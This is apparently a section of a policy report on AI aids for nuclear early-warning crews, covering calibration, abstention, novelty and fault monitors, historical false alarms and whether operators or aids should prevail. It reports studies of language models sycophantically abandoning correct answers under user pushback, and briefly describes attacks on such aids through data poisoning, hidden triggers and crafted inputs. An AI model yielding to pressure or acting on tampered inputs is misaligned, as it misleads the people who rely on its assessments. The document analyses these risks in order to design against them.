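A confidence score such as the one DIU has asked for is useful only if it is calibrated. To measure calibration, developers run the model on past tracks whose true cause is known and that were not in its training data. They group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a model labels 200 tracks with about 90% confidence and 150 of the labels are correct. It was right 75% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 15 percentage points.

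Averaging these gaps over all the groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tracks in group b and N is the total. Developers can often shrink the error without retraining the model by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant that gives the best match on held-out tracks. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence on every track without changing which label it chooses.

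A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. With about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, a model that gave every track a 1-in-1,201 chance of being a missile would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell a missile from a forest fire. Calibration error is also an average, so it can hide the errors that matter most. If 100,000 tracks include about 80 real launches, a model could give all 80 a near-zero probability and add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its calibration error. Developers therefore need to report separately how the model performs on real launches.

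Nobody has a record of real nuclear missile attacks on which to calibrate an aid, but how much this matters depends on what the aid judges. The 2011 instruction distinguishes detection (picking out a launch from background noise) from discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests). Developers have data for detection because countries regularly launch missiles and space rockets.

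Developers may not have enough launch data to support very high confidence. If a model makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than one launch in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 launches without a miss. The Space Force figures for 2023 imply about five real events a month, and at that rate collecting 3,000 would take 50 years. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites. Even at six a day, it would take less than a year and a half. The two sources probably count different things, so a buyer would want to know which count the developer had used.

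North America has never suffered a nuclear attack, so developers have no real cases for testing whether an aid can tell a real attack from a false alarm, and waiting will not help. They can use simulated attacks, but then they are calibrating the model to the simulation. A sensible aid would give a probability that a track is a missile and show where the missile seems to be heading, but give no percentage for whether the country is under attack.

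### Declining to answer

With abstention, the model classifies a track only if its confidence score is at or above a threshold set by the developers, and leaves the other tracks to people. Raising the threshold usually reduces the number of both errors and answers. The invented figures below are for a batch of 1,000 tracks.

| Confidence required | Tracks classified | Errors among them | Error rate | Tracks left to the crew |
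|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 18 | 2% | 100 |
| 95% | 700 | 7 | 1% | 300 |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 |

The trade-off is worthwhile only if the model's errors are mostly among its low-confidence answers. In this example, going from no threshold to 80% removes 22 errors and gives the crew 100 tracks to examine. Going from 95% to 99% removes five errors and adds 300 tracks. Two errors remain at the strictest setting, and the crew will be least inclined to check those because the model's confidence in them was almost 100%.

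The crew's workload limits how many events the model can decline. In 2023, Space Force personnel were tracking 6,500 potential events a month. If the model declined a tenth of them, crews would get about 21 doubtful cases a day and might start to accept them without careful checks. After the November 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and described a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the National Security Archive.

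Conformal prediction is a more formal method that sets the threshold from data instead of by hand. Developers run the model on known launches that it was not trained on, and give each one a score that is higher the less the model rates it as a launch. They set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of those launches score above it. The model may dismiss a new track only if the track scores above the threshold. As long as new launches are statistically similar to the old ones, the model will on average dismiss no more than the chosen share of them.

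With n known launches as examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Northrop Grumman's study may have contained roughly 80 real events, which would support a guarantee of missing no more than one launch in 81. If the developers demanded a lower rate, the model could never dismiss anything. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new weapon, or an old one that an enemy flies in a new way.

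Neither method determines what should happen after the model declines to answer. In most uses of AI, a declined case goes to a person who can take as long as necessary. A missile crew doesn't have that time, so the procedure must have a default. Under the 1980 rule, the forces stayed as they were without confidence or direct sensor data. The opposite default, treating every unclassified track as real, was close to what Strategic Air Command had been doing before. Two countries could buy the same aid with the same threshold and behave quite differently in a crisis if they chose different defaults.

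### Recognising the unfamiliar

Abstention fails when a model is wrong and confident, which can easily happen with inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a model combines a track's speed, altitude and other features into a score z, then converts the score into a probability that the track is a missile with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A typical missile might score 2, which gives 88%. An object much faster than anything in the training data might score 8, which gives 99.97%. The model is more confident about the second object only because it lies further from the boundary between missiles and everything else, even though no training example resembles that object. Large neural networks can make the same mistake.

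Novelty detection separately tests whether an input resembles the training data. A basic version records the average and spread of each feature among known tracks, then measures how far a new track lies from those averages and flags any track beyond a limit. Developers can set the limit so that, for example, only one in 100 familiar tracks triggers a flag. They can't know in advance what share of unfamiliar tracks the detector will catch, because that depends on how different those tracks are and whether the recorded features capture the difference.

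Developers can get some idea of how a novelty detector would handle an unfamiliar missile by leaving one type out of the training data and testing whether the detector flags it. Northrop Grumman's published result concerns familiar types, so it does not answer this question. Mishra and Reiner caution that narrow AI, the kind built for a single task, often needs retraining when its environment changes. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose logic people can follow and verify. A basic novelty detector like the one described here would meet that preference better than the classifier it monitors.

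The more serious difficulty is that a real nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar. Nobody has ever recorded hundreds of missiles rising at once from Russian fields and submarines, so a good novelty detector would flag such an event immediately. A crew that took "unfamiliar" to mean "probably false" would then doubt a real warning. The flag shows only that the classifier's confidence means little in this case and that the crew should look at the sensors themselves, and it is not evidence for or against an attack.

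### Watching the equipment

Fault monitors check the sensors, computers and communication lines, and do not try to recognise missiles. Equipment fails often enough to provide plenty of data, which gives these monitors a great advantage over the other methods. Most fault monitors are simple. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that followed each message through every stage of its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the message has changed on the way.

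The position of a monitor matters as much as its quality. If a chip corrupts a message before the sender calculates the code, the code will match and the false message will pass. NORAD's tracing programs handled that case by going back to the original data. NORAD's own screens would have been a bad place for a monitor, because they received their information by a different route than the other command posts did, and the Department of Defense reported that no false data ever appeared on them.

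After the false alarm on 3 June 1980, engineers changed the computer program to recognise the same error and block the false data. Three days later the error came back, the new safeguard did not stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Because the safeguard missed a known fault in a known machine, claims that AI will detect faults nobody has seen before deserve some caution.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. This is the most reliable answer to the objection that a monitor may share the fault it is meant to detect, but the backup could not produce some of the displays that NORAD used to assess an attack in detail. It also sent the same information to every command post. That was an improvement in normal use, but it removed one of the clues that had helped officers recognise the June alarms as false, the disagreement between their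 screens.

People provided another independent check through an arrangement called Voice Tell, in which the three main command centres kept a secure telephone line open. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski circulated, officers could use it to override false indications from the computers. The line was slower than a data link, but a faulty chip could not generate false missile reports on it.

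An AI aid would need the same separation. If a monitor uses the same satellite feed, training data and software libraries as the classifier, the two will tend to fail together. Petrov said the 1983 alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. If each check had independently caught only half of all false alarms, about one false alarm in 270 million would have passed 28 of them. One did pass about a year after the system entered service, so the checks, which all examined the output of the same satellite, were almost certainly not independent.

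### Which methods would have flagged the past alarms

Testing these methods on past alarms is somewhat unfair to the people who were there, since it is easy to design a check for a fault that investigators have already explained. A fairer test would use only checks that designers could reasonably have included beforehand.

| Alarm | Low confidence or abstention | Novelty detector | Fault and data monitors |
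|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, October 1979 | Possibly | Unlikely | Yes, with a check against known orbiting objects |
| NORAD, November 1979 | No | Yes, but also in a real attack | Yes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | No | Only if it watched outgoing messages | Yes |
| Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | Only with training on similar glare | Only if it included the sun's position | Not by testing equipment |

The radar off Oregon had tracked a real object, so a monitor of its equipment would have reported no fault. A model trained on many falling rocket bodies might have given a low probability of a missile, especially as another radar had made the same error a few weeks earlier. A simpler aid could have compared each new radar track with the official catalogue of objects in orbit and shown at once that this one might be a falling rocket body. GAO describes a separate computer centre at NORAD that kept the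 catalogue and predicted where the objects would come down. The catalogue was imperfect because the centre's computers were too weak to run the most accurate calculations for most of the 4,000 or more objects.

In November 1979, confidence scores would probably have made matters worse, since a classifier could have been very sure that the simulated tracks were real. A novelty detector would have flagged 1,400 simultaneous missiles, with the drawback already described. Checking where the data came from would have worked, but it would have saved only seconds, because officers noticed the mismatch within about a minute. A change to the wiring was more useful because, according to Brown's explanation, which Odom passed on, nobody could any longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned.

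A perfectly accurate AI classifier might have made no difference in June 1980. NORAD's main computer had not indicated an attack, as Brown told Carter, and the chip downstream of it could have garbled the classifier's confidence score along with the number of missiles. Simple checks on the outgoing messages would have done much better. The count at Strategic Air Command jumped from two missiles to 200 and later to 2,020. A Pentagon screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had all already landed, although the Pentagon had not been hit. A rule that rejected impossible sequences would have caught that without machine learning.

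The 1983 alarm is the hardest of the four. A monitor running the same tests as Petrov's crew would also have found no malfunction. A poorly calibrated model might give the same "highest" reliability rating to an input its designers did not expect. Better calibration would have helped only if the data had included earlier cases of sunlight on high cloud at that angle, and the satellite system was too new to have many.

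A check on the sun's position might have worked. Astronomers can calculate that position years ahead, and the satellite's orbit was known, so software could have marked the minutes when glare was likely. But the Soviet engineers would have had to anticipate the problem, and they believed that their choice of viewing angle had dealt with background light. Designers now know that glare is a risk, and the 2011 American instruction lists it with the aurora among the background noise that crews must distinguish from a launch.

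The four cases support simple checks on where data came from and whether they were physically possible. Engineers could have built these checks at the time, and they would have flagged both NORAD alarms and probably Oregon too. The statistical methods are better suited to the kind of alarm Petrov faced, where working equipment misreads a natural phenomenon. Such alarms make up most of a warning centre's daily work, so these methods could be valuable even though they would have helped little in the famous cases.

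### Provoking doubt on purpose

An enemy who knew that low confidence would delay a response could try to lower the aid's confidence. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how attackers could poison the data that a model learns from, plant hidden triggers in its code, or craft inputs that distort its analysis. Cruder methods might also work, such as dazzling a satellite with a laser, jamming a radar, or firing the first missiles on odd trajectories so that the novelty detector flags them.

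A few minutes of uncertainty could be enough for the attacker, even if the attack were visible, because bombers and command aircraft need that time to take off. Stray errors just before a real attack might have the same effect, a possibility that Hart and Goldwater raised after June 1980.

The 1980 rule offered a partial defence against corruption of NORAD's computers, because direct sensor data could replace NORAD's statement of confidence. An enemy would also have had to blind the satellites or the coastal radars, which would itself have been alarming. Sensor data needs a similar way to bypass an AI aid. A doubt flag should never delete a track or stop a warning from going up the chain. It should accompany the warning and include its cause, since "this satellite is facing the sun" and "this track resembles nothing on record" call for different checks. If several unrelated sensors raise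 flags within the same few minutes, the crew should treat that as a possible sign of attack.

The risk of tampering weakens the case for self-reported doubt but does not defeat it. An aid that never reported doubt would be open to the same tampering, and the crew would have no hint that anything was wrong. The Federation's memo recommends mock attacks on both the software and its operators before deployment, and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Tests of a doubt flag should include simulated nuclear attacks in which the flag is misleading, because every flag will look like a success if developers test only with false alarms.

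Secrecy is a natural defence too, and it may explain why the procedures of June 1980 are still censored. An enemy who does not know the threshold will find it harder to stay just below it. Hayes argues instead that nuclear-armed states should share their early-warning procedures as a minimum step towards avoiding war by mistake. Russia and the United States could do some of both by telling each other that a doubt flag leads to a second check with different sensors, but keeping secret how much doubt triggers the flag.

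## The case for letting the operator's doubt prevail

An aid can flag only the problems that its developers designed it to detect. In September 1983 the Soviet computer gave its false alert the highest reliability rating, but Petrov doubted it. Several writers on nuclear policy conclude from such cases that people must stay free to question the machine.

Designers could protect the operator's freedom to act on doubt in two ways. A deferring aid lets an operator who doubts its assessment stop the assessment from going up the chain of command, or attach a qualification to it. A false-alarm adviser supports the operator's case by searching for evidence that the alarm is false and sending that evidence up with the warning. Sankaran (2019) proposed an adviser of this kind in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*.

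### How each design would work at the console

Sankaran did not describe a console, so the table fills in the details with one plausible arrangement.

| | Deferring aid | False-alarm adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | The operator, from the sensor data | The operator, from the sensor data |
| What the aid shows | Its assessment, its confidence and its main reasons | The best evidence that the alarm is false, with links to the data |
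| What the system records | Both judgements, their times and the operator's reason for objecting | The same, plus every search, including those that found nothing |
| What the next level receives | After a stop, only the operator's report; after a qualification, the assessment and the objection | The warning, the operator's judgement and the case for a false alarm |

The operator enters a judgement before seeing the aid's assessment because a doubt formed afterwards is partly a reaction to it. Judging first also keeps the operator alert. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, think it unrealistic to expect a person to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake. Waiting for the operator takes time, so the console might reveal the assessment after 30 seconds whether or not the operator has entered a judgement.

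The wording of the assessment matters too. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may not fit the wider situation. For the same reason, a warning aid should report a heat source moving like a missile and let people judge whether it is an attack.

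When an aid defers to the operator, it matters a great deal whether the operator can stop an assessment or only qualify it. Stopping it is close to withholding a warning, since the next level never learns that the aid's assessment differed from the operator's. If the operator qualifies it instead, the next level still receives the assessment, along with a note of doubt that takes a few seconds to read.

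A false-alarm adviser should probably start automatically on every serious alarm. If it waited for a request, it would help only operators who already had doubts, but help is more important for an operator who believes a false alarm.

### Why a person might know better

Sankaran describes two kinds of stress on people in the chain of command. One comes from too much information and too little time. He thinks the American warning system already handles this fairly well and that AI might bring only small improvements. The other is the fear of causing enormous loss of life by mistake, which faster processing does not relieve. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". In Sankaran's view, individuals have prevented accidental war by insisting on another explanation for an alarm, and an adviser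 could routinely supply such explanations.

His two examples are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended in 1983 that the United States not raise its readiness when Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called Perroots's recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and found that the officers in charge had acted on instinct. They made the right choice without understanding the political situation, so the example is hardly evidence that people understand it better than machines do. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier study in which human judgement frequently averted nuclear incidents, but they also warn that people in a crisis fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling.

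Political context is still a serious reason to let the operator's doubt prevail. Sensors can show that a missile is rising but not why anyone would have fired it. Agahi writes that recognising a genuine threat requires understanding the political and military situation, and that AI may lack this understanding. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green call automation "often brittle" for much the same reason in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

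Probability theory supports them up to a point:

odds of attack after the warning = odds before it × (chance of this warning in an attack ÷ chance of it otherwise)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the odds of an attack in any given hour of a calm month are one to a million, the warning raises them to only one to a thousand. If the odds in a severe crisis are already one to a thousand, the same warning makes them even. Anyone who ignores the political situation can therefore misjudge the warning badly.

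But by the same calculation, operators should believe alarms more readily in a crisis, when a false one is most dangerous. Petrov's alarm came in a year of high tension, and an officer who followed the political news closely might have been more inclined to believe it. And an enemy planning a surprise attack would try to manipulate the context.

Sankaran notes that NORAD already assesses sensor data against current intelligence before passing its assessment up. A console operator usually knows less about diplomacy than the people on the conference call do, so the argument that humans have context machines lack supports sending the operator's doubt to those people, but gives the operator little reason to settle the matter alone. Machines also may not always lack that context. Horowitz and colleagues were writing mainly about rule-based systems, and in September 2026 the DIU requested software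 that reads intelligence reports alongside sensor data.

An odd attack pattern can also be evidence of a false alarm, as the small number of missiles was for Petrov, and an adviser could point it out automatically. But the number of missiles is a poor guide by itself. The false attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 had 1,400 missiles, about as many as anyone would expect in a real one. The reasoning also assumes an enemy with a large arsenal, since a real attack by a country with only a dozen missiles would be small too.

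Finally, supporters point out that nobody can call back a missile launched on a false alarm, whereas a country that wrongly doubts a real warning may still have forces left to retaliate. The strength of this argument depends on that country's forces and plans.

Governments have said little about whether the operator or the aid should prevail when they disagree. In 2024 Depp and Scharre wanted the Pentagon to explain whether its promise of a human "in the loop" let a person simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation, or required that person to understand the data and form a separate judgement. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control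 of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp called a valuable first step. That agreement does not settle whether a warning officer may overrule an aid, so console designers may end up deciding that without instructions.

### What an aid's agreement is worth

If an aid withdraws its assessment whenever an operator objects, the withdrawal adds no evidence that the alarm is false, because the aid would also withdraw if the operator objected during a real attack. People at the next level may not realise this and may count the operator's objection and the aid's withdrawal as two independent judgements.

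Suppose the people on the next level's conference call start with even odds that an attack is real, and that the operator and the aid are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. If the aid reports an attack and the operator objects, the two judgements cancel out and the chance of an attack is still 50%. But if the aid defers to the operator, and the people on the call hear only that both judge the alarm false, they would treat this as two independent judgements and put the chance of an attack at 6%. They would have no way of knowing that the evidence still supports 50%.

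A simple classifier does not have this problem unless somebody builds it in, because its score stays the same however long an operator argues. The problem is more serious for aids built on language models, which can answer questions and explain their output. These models often abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

A mild challenge is sometimes enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models had room to reason, they abandoned between 4% and 20% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the test. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports higher rates, 42% and 43%, for two small models under several kinds of pushback.

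Flatly contradicting a model does more damage than asking whether it is sure. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek whether hotel reviews were genuine. "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers. When the user asserted the opposite of the model's answer, the models went from right to wrong in 13% to 27.5% of all trials, or 23% to 53% of the trials in which their first answer was correct. The exact figures are uncertain, because the reported changes of answer imply that average accuracy fell by about 13 points, while the paper reports a fall of 6.

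A user can sway a model without claiming authority. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that interpret images and found that they accepted a wrong answer 58% of the time on average when the user simply stated it, compared with 45% when the user appealed to authority.

Persistence is even more effective. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn. They tested four commercial models on 100 questions, each containing a false assumption. Within five turns, the models had endorsed the false assumption, or had failed to correct it at the outset, in 25% to 51% of cases. Within 25 turns, the range was 65% to 97%. A missile crew has time for perhaps five exchanges, so the lower range is more relevant, but it is still high enough to be a serious concern. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning,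 it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven leading models. On moral questions, a user's mildly stated opinion changed the answer about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own answers had been split than when they had been unanimous. This is the most worrying result for early warning because crews need an aid most for ambiguous tracks, where a model like these would be most likely to echo the operator.

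The eleven models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did not change its position on the moral questions. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation when challenged and correct itself, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without showing any work. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviours. None of the studies used sensor data or trained officers, so a buyer would have to repeat the tests on the actual aid.

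### What makes a model hold its ground

Telling a model to stick to its answers does not help much. When Lee instructed one model not to change its answer without a reason, the share of correct answers it dropped fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, a difference too small to matter.

Stronger methods reduce yielding, but most also make the model less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that a group of other models had unanimously chosen a different answer, then tried several prompts meant to protect correct answers. On a broad knowledge test, the most effective prompt from earlier research preserved an extra 8% of correct answers when the group was wrong. It also made the models 15 points less likely to accept a correction when the group was right.

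Training has similar side effects. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions. Its rate of yielding without evidence fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting itself when shown real evidence also fell, by about 50. Training for both resistance and correction only partly solved the problem. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) is more encouraging. Its training method reduced yielding across five base models, even under kinds of pressure not included in the training.

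A warning aid would be seriously flawed if it failed to take into account an operator's new information, such as that a test is running or that a satellite is facing the sun. Ma and colleagues found that models corrected themselves less often, by 7 to 15 points on average, when the same evidence appeared as the user's own opinion rather than as a reference note. An operator's objection should therefore include a link to the evidence wherever possible.

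Lee's experiment also gives a rule for when giving way pays. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that it then corrects, and k the share of right answers that it drops. Its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

and so it improves only if a is below c / (c + k). One small model, starting from 66% accuracy, corrected 43% of its wrong answers and dropped 14% of its right ones. The break-even point was 76%, and the model gained about 6 points. An aid that was right 95% of the time, with the same habits, would lose about 11 points. On an easier test the same model dropped only 4% of its right answers, and at those rates the 95% aid would lose about one point.

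Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, whereas a good operator objects mainly when the aid is mistaken. An aid that yields to such an operator could well become more accurate, but the improvement would come from the operator's objection, which people at the next level can read for themselves.

In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, having the model work through the question before committing to an answer was the only approach that improved both its resistance to wrong answers and its acceptance of right ones. This helped only on subjects where the model could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and made no clear difference on questions of recall. They think this is because a calculation gives the model evidence that does not come from the people disagreeing with it, which no change of wording can do.

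This suggests that the assessment should come from software that the operator's conversation with a language model can't alter, and that runs again only when new data arrive. The language model could explain the result and record the operator's objection, but should not be able to change the score. The next level of command would receive the original assessment, the objection and any rerun as separate items. Operators would still need enough training to object sensibly. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, suggests that people who run such systems may need a better technical understanding of how the algorithms fail.

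### Could the adviser talk an operator out of a true warning?

A false-alarm adviser's job is always to argue that the alarm is false, so its arguing this is not evidence that it is. Its findings are evidence of a false alarm only if they turn up more often in false alarms than in real attacks.

Some persuasive findings do not help an operator tell a real attack from a false alarm. Depp and Scharre list the absence of a radar track among Petrov's reasons for doubt, but Soviet radars could not yet have seen the missiles in a real attack either. An AI adviser that put "no radar confirmation" at the top of its case in the third minute would be accurate and convincing, but it would not help the operator decide. The console should instead show when radar ought to detect something, and mention a missing radar track only after that time.

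Suppose developers test an adviser and find that it makes a convincing case that the alarm is false in 70% of false alarms and 5% of simulated attacks. Such a case is strong evidence, because it is 14 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. Yet an operator who always accepted it would dismiss one real attack in 20. An enemy could try to raise that share by planting clues that the adviser looks for, such as an announcement of a satellite launch from the same area an hour before the attack.

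The adviser would also influence leaders when it failed to find a convincing case for doubt. At the rates above, it would fail in 95% of real attacks and 30% of false alarms, so a failure would roughly triple the odds of a real attack. Leaders might take that as permission to launch. Sankaran partly intends this, since he wants to reassure them that they are "sanctioning a valid and justified course of action". But if a poorer adviser made a convincing case in only 20% of false alarms, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.2. Leaders might feel just as reassured, even though the failure would give them almost no reason to be.

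Sankaran would train the adviser on past false alarms and warning failures. Only a few are well documented, and their causes differed so much that the next one may resemble none of them. More basically, a model trained only on false alarms can learn what they look like, but not how to distinguish them from an attack. An adviser that runs specific checks on the equipment, launch notices and current exercises would be safer than one that judges how much an alarm resembles earlier ones.

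The adviser might also give up its position too easily. Sankaran wants it to argue "in the face of overwhelming fear of an impending attack", which means arguing with frightened senior officers. Tang and colleagues found that emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with weakening a model's position, which happened in 44% of the turns that used one. An adviser based on a similar model could drop a sound case under emotional pressure from a general. Like the assessment, the case should be sent up as a fixed document, so that officers can't pressure the adviser into changing it.

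### Pairing it with the opposite case

One remedy is a second adviser that argues from the same data that the attack is real. The operator would read both cases, and the next level would receive them too. This would at least expose weak arguments, such as the one based on the missing radar track, since the second adviser could reply that any missiles would still be beyond radar range.

Some evidence supports letting the operator's doubt prevail. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, and more accurate still when the debaters were trained to be persuasive. In Hussain and Nielbo's own broad knowledge test, models gave up 23% of their right answers when faced with a mistaken group, but only 15% when one correct voice was added. A Devil's Advocate prompt, which added a second wrong answer, had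 no clear effect. If this holds for people, an opposing case helps when it contains something true and relevant, but disagreement alone achieves little.

Asking one model to write both cases is probably not enough. Jittham had models list reasons for and against their first answer and then decide again. This recovered some of the accuracy they lost when contradicted, but they were still less accurate than when they answered only once. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of using two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to protect against spoofing and unreliable models. The same separation would suit paired advisers.

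Two cases also take longer to read than one. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, two cases of 60 words each would take half a minute to read. That delay seems acceptable for an intercontinental missile, but it may not be for one fired from a submarine close to the coast.

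Giving both cases equal space can also mislead, because it suggests that the evidence is balanced even when one side has a confirmed equipment fault and the other has only a general suspicion of the enemy. The console should therefore show, for each finding, the share of false alarms and of simulated attacks in which it appeared during testing. If the advisers disagree about something the crew can check, such as whether a satellite is facing the sun, the console should show that disagreement first. If they disagree only about what an enemy would do, the crew cannot settle the question and should send both cases up the chain of command.

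## The case for keeping operators to procedure

Sending both cases up the chain of command is itself a procedure, and it limits what operators may do with their doubts. On a stricter view, operators should follow the written steps throughout and pass a warning up whatever they think of it. Planners would build any useful checks into the steps beforehand, for example by requiring crews to compare a warning with direct sensor data before anyone raises the alert. Planners can spend months designing such a check and testing it in exercises, whereas an officer on duty has a few minutes to judge a warning.

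Past alarms give this view some support. Operators resolved roughly eight of about a dozen known incidents by following procedure, usually by comparing one source of data with another. Brown drew a similar lesson from the November 1979 alarm, telling Carter in an explanation that Odom passed on that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". He credited the separate paths by which warning data reached the command posts, which kept one computer's mistake from misleading all of them. But Brown was defending a system that his own department ran, and less than seven months later false missile displays sent bomber crews to their aircraft. He also praised a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes, so he was not arguing that operators should always follow procedure.

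Layers of checking can also block a true warning. Suppose warnings pass through three command posts, and each post independently dismisses 5% of true warnings by mistake. If any post can stop a warning, only about 86% of true warnings will reach the leaders, whereas all of them will if the posts can only add comments. Supporters of strict procedure can therefore welcome many checks and still refuse to give any of them a veto.

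### Reports that mean the same on every shift

A general who receives a warning needs to know how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose two officers each report high confidence in 90% of real attacks, but the careful one also reports it in 1% of false alarms, and the other in 30%. A high-confidence report is then 90 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm if it comes from the careful officer, and three times as likely if it comes from the other. If the general has no idea which of them is on duty, the figure is about six, and most of the benefit of the careful officer's work is lost.

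A common procedure would narrow that gap. It would make the reports consistent, though not necessarily accurate. If the steps are bad, every shift will make the same mistake.

Deterrence is another reason to want predictable reports. A country that fears a surprise attack wants its enemy to expect that a warning will reach the country's leaders in time. If the enemy thinks an officer who doubts the warning might hold it back, a surprise attack looks a little more promising.

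Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the related idea that taking discretion away from people makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, with different kinds of Russian threat. All three experiments gave some evidence that threats backed by an automatic launch system were more credible or more effective than explicit threats without one, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, though not the politicians, also thought that automation made accidental use more likely. These findings only weakly support strict warning procedures, because the experiments concerned launching weapons, not reporting an attack.

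A country's forces also affect how much its deterrent depends on warning. Bombers and command aircraft need warning to take off in time, while missile submarines at sea don't. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that analysts generally expect these submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate. A country that relies on them, as Britain does, therefore loses less if an officer hesitates.

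### Why successful disobedience is poor evidence

Petrov's story is the best-known argument against strict procedure, but it comes from a one-sided record. Every known alarm was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at the data would have been right each time. Departures from procedure are also more likely to become famous when they turn out well. The Soviet commander who set off the alarm of January 1978 departed from procedure too, but hardly anyone has heard of him. If an officer wrongly dismissed a real attack, historians would treat it as a failure of warning rather than an example of independent thinking.

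Evidence on how people treat true warnings has to come from outside nuclear early warning. Pearl Harbor and the October 1973 war are famous examples, but they are also a selected sample. Historians study them because the attacks happened, and few people write about the times an officer correctly dismissed a radar report. The two cases show that capable people sometimes dismiss true warnings, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

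### The radar at Opana, 1941

At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two army privates at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft 137 miles to the north. The island's other radars had shut down two minutes earlier, so nobody could confirm the contact. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, the privates first reported it to the information centre at 7:06. The officer there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, remembered taking the call at about 7:20. He told them not to worry, and the Japanese attack began at about 7:50. The report therefore came 30 to 45 minutes before the attack, which is about the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

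Tyler had reasons for his answer. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* recounts that a friend in the bomber force had told him that a local station played Hawaiian music all night to guide bombers in from the mainland. Tyler had heard the music on his drive to work. A flight of B-17s was due, and the contact was roughly on their course. He used the kind of background knowledge that supporters of operator judgement value, and it misled him. A false-alarm adviser could have made things worse by finding the B-17 schedule and making a convincing case that the contact was those bombers.

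But Tyler did not break any rule. In *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, taken by the Roberts Commission at the first official inquiry, he said he did not know his duties. He was on his second shift and had received no training. No controller was on duty, and the plotters had left for breakfast. Colonel Bergquist, who had arranged for pilots to work there, told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that the centre was not operating as an information centre should. Every board that examined Tyler's conduct cleared him.

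Opana is therefore better evidence for having a procedure than for following one. If a written rule had told the duty officer to report any large unidentified formation, he would have passed the warning up. Tyler also testified that nothing was standing ready that morning, so the warning might not have changed much. Nuclear warning centres have trained crews and written steps, which makes this particular failure unlikely there, but crews can still be tempted to explain a detection away with a plausible story.

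### The warnings before October 1973

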